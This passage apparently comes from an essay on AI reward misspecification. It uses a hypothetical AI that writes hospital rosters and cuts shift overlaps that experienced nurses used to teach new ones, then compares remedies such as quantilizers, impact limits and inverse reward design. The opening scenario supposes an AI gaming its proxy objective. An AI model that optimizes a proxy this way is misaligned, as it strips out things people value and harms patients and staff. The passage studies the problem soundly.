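Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write nurses' rosters that reduce overtime and patients' waiting times. Shifts have always overlapped by half an hour, and experienced nurses use that time to teach new ones. Nobody planned the teaching or thinks of it as something a roster provides. The overlap uses paid hours, so removing it improves the proxy.

Each remedy could save the teaching, but only under certain conditions:

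| Remedy | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| More scores or a longer rubric | A person or a model suggests a criterion that depends on the teaching |
| Discovering what the reward favours | The tool reports shorter overlaps, and a reader realises what they were for |
| Holding everything else still | The hospital includes overlap among the things the system may not change |
| Revising the proxy, or stopping when things get worse | Badly taught nurses make visible mistakes soon enough for managers to connect them with the roster |
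| Penalties and quantilizers | Nearly all the reference rosters contain an overlap |
| Inverse reward design | The system notices that a roster without overlap is unlike those the managers had in mind |
| Inference from the present state | The system concludes that people wouldn't keep paying for an overlap that had no use |
| Held-out proxies | The collection includes a requirement that fails when the teaching stops |

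Of these remedies, a quantilizer comes closest to working when nobody has noticed the unmeasured feature. If two in every 1,000 rosters written by managers had no overlap between shifts, choosing at random from the top 10% would produce such a roster at most 2% of the time. Inference from the present state could also work, because the hospital pays for the overlap every day, which suggests that people want it. This inference would not protect teaching that took place in a free moment and cost the hospital nothing.

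Staying close to old rosters also preserves their faults. To remove an unpopular pattern of night shifts that appears in nearly all of them, managers must let the system depart further from past practice. They could make an exception for night shifts alone, but loosening the limit in general would also weaken the protection for the overlap, which they don't know matters.
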